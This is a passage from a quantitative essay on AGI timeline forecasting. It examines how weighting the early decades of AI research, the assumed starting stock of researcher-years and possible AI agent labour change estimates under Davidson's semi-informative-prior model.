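| Count starts at the end of 1985 | 3.5% | 9.4% | 17.8% |

The choice of weighting makes little difference with a starting probability of 1/1000, where the lowest and highest estimates differ by about half a percentage point, but at 1/100 they differ by more than six points.

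### How large the starting stock was

The two rows with a founding weight of 10 differ only in the starting stock, 91 or 909, yet their numbers of failed trials differ by about 230. Any tenfold increase in the stock contains 231 trials, so a field's first tenfold growth counts as much as its last, even if it took only a dozen people a few years. Starting from 91 instead of 909 therefore adds a tenfold increase to the beginning of the record.

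Nobody knows how many researcher-years had gone into AI by 1956. Davidson's estimate of 91 follows from his assumption of steady growth, which is standard in economics but has no historical evidence to support it in the case of AI. A forecaster who counts only work aimed at thinking machines could say it had barely begun and put the total at 10. Another could include the mathematical study of computation, cybernetics, and McCulloch and Pitts's artificial neuron. The early conference on calculating machines and human thinking listed 268 experts, and if each had spent four years on related work, the total would be about 1,000.

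With a stock of 10 and the same research after 1956, the record to 2020 contains 893 failed trials, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7.2%. With a stock of 1,000, it contains 432, and the chance is 9.0%. That gap is wider than the one between founding weights of 0.1 and 10, so a forecaster's time is better spent questioning the assumed stock of 91 than estimating the founders' ability.

Starting the count later makes the stock easier to estimate but doesn't remove the founding decades from the calculation. If the count starts at the end of 1985, the founders' researcher-years become the starting stock. Multiplying them by ten gives 148 failed trials and a 9.6% chance of AGI by 2036, while dividing them by ten gives 585 failed trials and an 8.4% chance. With this start date, giving the founders more weight raises the estimated chance of AGI, because their failures no longer count but their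 work still enlarges the starting stock.

### Weighting the failures instead

An evidential weight is the number of ordinary failures that one failure counts for, so it multiplies the number of trials. If the founding decades have evidential weight w, the number of failed trials to 2020 is 315w + 357. The starting stock and the number of later trials are the same as in the headcount.

| Evidential weight on founding trials | Failed trials to 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
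|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,503 | 3.4% |
| 2 | 986 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 671 | 8.0% |
| 0.7 | 577 | 8.3% |
| 1/3 | 461 | 8.9% |
| 1/7 | 402 | 9.1% |
| 0 | 357 | 9.4% |

Evidential weights have a much larger effect than input weights when they are high. An input weight of 10 on the founding researcher-years adds 22 failures, while an evidential weight of 10 adds more than 2,800, because the founding decades contain only about 3% of the researcher-years to 2020 on Davidson's curve but 47% of the proportional trials.

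An evidential weight of 10 would be hard to defend, though. It would mean that each trial in the founding decades had ten times the usual chance of producing AGI, on machines a million times slower than Moravec's lowest estimate of the brain's speed.

The weights of 1/7 and 1/3 come from the earlier example of two routes to AGI, where a failure of symbolic AI counted a seventh to a third as much as a failure of large-scale learning. Applying them to every founding trial raises the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 9%. A larger discount would add little, because even a weight of zero gives only 9.4%.

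Giving the founding decades a weight of zero is the same as starting the count at the end of 1985. Davidson's alternative start date of 2000 also removes the late 1980s and the 1990s, leaving 20 years and 210 failed trials. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 168/(1,265 + 210 + 168), or 10%, compared with 8% when the count starts in 1956. When trials are calendar years, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

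The same calculation reproduces the rise from 15% to 25% in his high estimate. That estimate uses a first-trial probability of 1/100, which gives b = 419, and growth of 16% a year, which gives 14.9 trials a year. Counting from 1956, there are 955 failures followed by 239 new trials by 2036, so the chance is 239/1,613. Counting from 2000, there are only 298 failures, so the chance is 239/956.

A forecaster who can't choose between these weightings can combine them. Davidson's method gives each forecasting rule an initial weight, then reduces it if the rule made the failure so far look surprising. With one virtual success, the chance of no AGI in n trials is b/(b + n). That is 65% for both the headcount and a tenfold input weight that leaves the stock unchanged, and 78% for a count that starts at the end of 1985. Three equal initial weights become 31%, 31% and 38%, and the combined chance of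 AGI by 2036 is 8.2%. The late start gains a little weight because it implied a lower chance of AGI by 2020.

That small change has even less effect on Davidson's overall forecast, which initially gives 30% of the weight to rules based on researcher-years, 30% to calendar years, 30% to computing power and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. A one-point change in the researcher-year figure moves the total by about a third of a point.

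Some of his other inputs change the estimate more than the weighting does. For example, using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the researcher-year figure from 7.9% to 5.8%, a larger change than any input weight in the tables produces at the same first-trial probability.

### If every researcher-year were a trial

A quality weight seems to fit most naturally in an absolute count, since a researcher-year worth ten others would count as ten trials. On Davidson's curve, the founding decades contain 1,990 of the 72,232 researcher-years worked from 1956 to 2020, or 2.8%. Weighting those researcher-years by 10 raises the number of trials spent by 25%, from 72,232 to 90,144. Extra weight never lowers the count, and the count doesn't depend on the starting stock.

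The effect on the forecast can still be tiny. Converting the first-trial probability as before means assuming a 50% chance of AGI after a typical field has grown at 4.3% a year for 299 years. By then, the field has done about 290,000 times the work in its starting stock, or 26.6 million researcher-years if the stock was 91. The 311,778 researcher-years from 2020 to 2036 then give a 1.2% chance of AGI, and the chance is still 1.2% after adding 17,900 failures for the founders.

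The weight matters only if the forecaster expected AGI to take far less work. Someone who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the first 100,000 researcher-years would put the chance by 2036 at 64% with a headcount and 62% with a founding weight of 10.

The low figure for 2036 comes with a very confident forecast for later in the century, which is one of Davidson's reasons for rejecting the absolute count. A forecaster in 1956 using the two conversions above, and expecting 11% growth to continue, would have given these chances of AGI:

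| By the start of | Absolute trials | Proportional trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2056 | 10% | 45% |
| 2076 | 48% | 50% |
| 2096 | 88% | 54% |

Both counts reach a 50% chance at about the same time, because the conversion requires it. But under the absolute count, more than three quarters of the probability falls in a span of forty years.

The same curve shows the size of Davidson's other problem, that the absolute count never gives a pessimistic forecast while the field keeps growing. If the field grows 11% a year, each year's work is 11% of everything before it, so once the failures far outnumber b, the chance of success in the next year settles at 0.11/1.11, or about 10%.

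A founding weight can't fix this. Counting each researcher-year from the first thirty years as ten or a hundred adds a fixed number of failed trials, which soon becomes negligible as the total grows exponentially.

### The count at the end of 2026

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026 and the field has kept growing at 11%, there will have been 71 years of failure, or 745 proportional trials. The nine years from then to the start of 2036 would add 94 more. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 94/(1,265 + 745 + 94), or 4.5%.

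Most of the fall from 8.0% is due to the shorter time left. The chance over the next sixteen years, instead of nine, would be 7.7%, so seven more years of failure have lowered the forecaster's sixteen-year estimate by only about 0.3 points.

The founding weight still changes the answer by less than one percentage point. A weight of 10 gives 4.2% if the starting stock is unchanged and 4.7% if it changes. A weight of 0.1 gives 4.5% and 4.1% in the same two cases. Starting the count at the end of 1985 gives 5.3%.

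The assumption of 11% growth in the number of researchers comes from data that ended in 2019. Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018. The table keeps 11% growth up to 2019, then applies different rates from 2020 until 2036, ranging from 3%, the lowest in Davidson's sources, to 40%, the highest in niplav's model.

| Growth in researchers from 2020 | Failed trials by the end of 2026 | New trials by 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
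|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 729 | 54 | 2.6% |
| 11% | 745 | 94 | 4.5% |
| 21% | 767 | 158 | 7.2% |
| 40% | 818 | 289 | 12% |

Faster growth adds few failures because it has lasted only seven years, but it greatly increases the work still to come. Total researcher-years also grow more slowly at first than the number of researchers, as Davidson explains in a note. If the number of researchers starts growing at 21% a year in 2020, total researcher-years grow by only 12% that year and by 17% in 2026. A forecaster who assumed that trials also grow at 21% a year would overstate both columns.

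None of these curves is based on a good headcount for the whole period. Steady 11% growth from ten people implies about 7,200 researchers in 2019, but one of Davidson's sources counted 22,400 who published that year. The calculation can instead use the middle estimate of 16,000 researcher-years for the founding decades and niplav's mean of 1.7 million for the total through 2025. With the stock still at 91, this gives 988 failed trials by the end of 2025, compared with 734 on the 11% curve. If the total then grew by 11% a year, the chance of AGI in the following ten years would be 4.4% instead of 5.0%.

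With these headcounts, giving the founding years a weight of 10 and leaving the stock unchanged raises the failures only from 988 to 997. The founding headcount is uncertain, but the whole record contains 988 trials whether the founders' field did 6,000 or 31,000 researcher-years of work, as long as the 1.7 million is right. The number of trials before 1986 does change, from 422 at the low end to 586 at the high end, which matters to anyone who discounts the early failures.

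### AI agents as researchers

These growth rates all count only people as researchers, so they can't last indefinitely. In a note Open Philanthropy published with the report, Davidson calculates that 12.9% annual growth until 2100 would turn 22,000 researchers into about 360 million, or 5% of the present world population. He therefore expects the number to level off, assuming nobody uses AI systems to increase the effective number of researchers.

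AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now do some research work, so this assumption is no longer safe. There are at least three ways to count this work.

The crudest weighting counts running time, so one agent working for a year is one researcher-year. But a laboratory can start a thousand copies of the same agent in an afternoon, and if they all try the same idea, they do little more than one copy would. The count would depend mainly on how many machines the laboratory rented.

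Another method counts how long a person would have taken to do the same work. An agent that finishes in an hour what takes an engineer a week has done about a fiftieth of a researcher-year. This is closer to the definition of effort in the growth model, but it gives full credit for experiments that no laboratory would have paid a person to run. It also has to subtract the time people spend checking the agent's work and correcting its mistakes.

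The remaining option is to count only people and treat agents as tools. Forecasters already treat Lisp, time-sharing and every later improvement in software this way, all of which let researchers do more in a year. In the growth model, the exponent φ covers how past progress helps present researchers, so also counting agents as researchers could count the same help twice.

The tool method also has a weakness, because Davidson derives proportional trials by assuming that the number of researchers, L, grows independently of the level of AI technology, A. If better AI supplies more researchers, growth in A raises L, which raises A again. Each 1% increase in human researcher-years would then advance technology by more than the last, so it would no longer be right to assume that each increase has the same chance of producing AGI. A forecast based on the old count would underestimate the future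 chance of AGI, although the count would still be a fair summary of the past.

The choice between these methods can change the forecast more than any plausible weight on the founders. Suppose human research keeps growing at 11%, and from the start of 2027 agents do as much research as people, measured by the time people would have needed to do it. The nine years to 2036 then contain 142 new trials instead of 94, and the chance of AGI rises from 4.5% to 6.6%. If people and agents together do ten times the human work, the number of new trials rises to 282 and the chance to 12%.

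By contrast, multiplying the founders' work by ten moved the figure by about a third of a point. The founders' researcher-years are about 1% of the total at the end of 2026, whereas a tenfold increase from then on would mean that agents had worked nearly all of the researcher-years in 2036. Whether an agent's researcher-year is worth as much as a person's is the same kind of question as whether McCarthy's was worth more than an average researcher's today, but it affects the forecast far more.

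Counting AI agents as researchers also breaks the rules for Davidson's isolated forecaster, who may know how much effort went into AI but not what AI has achieved. A forecaster who learned that thousands of new researchers were programs would know a great deal about the state of the technology. An agent that could fully replace a researcher at no greater cost would already meet a large part of the definition of AGI. A forecaster who expects such agents to supply most of the new trials has therefore assumed much of the success that the trials are used to predict.
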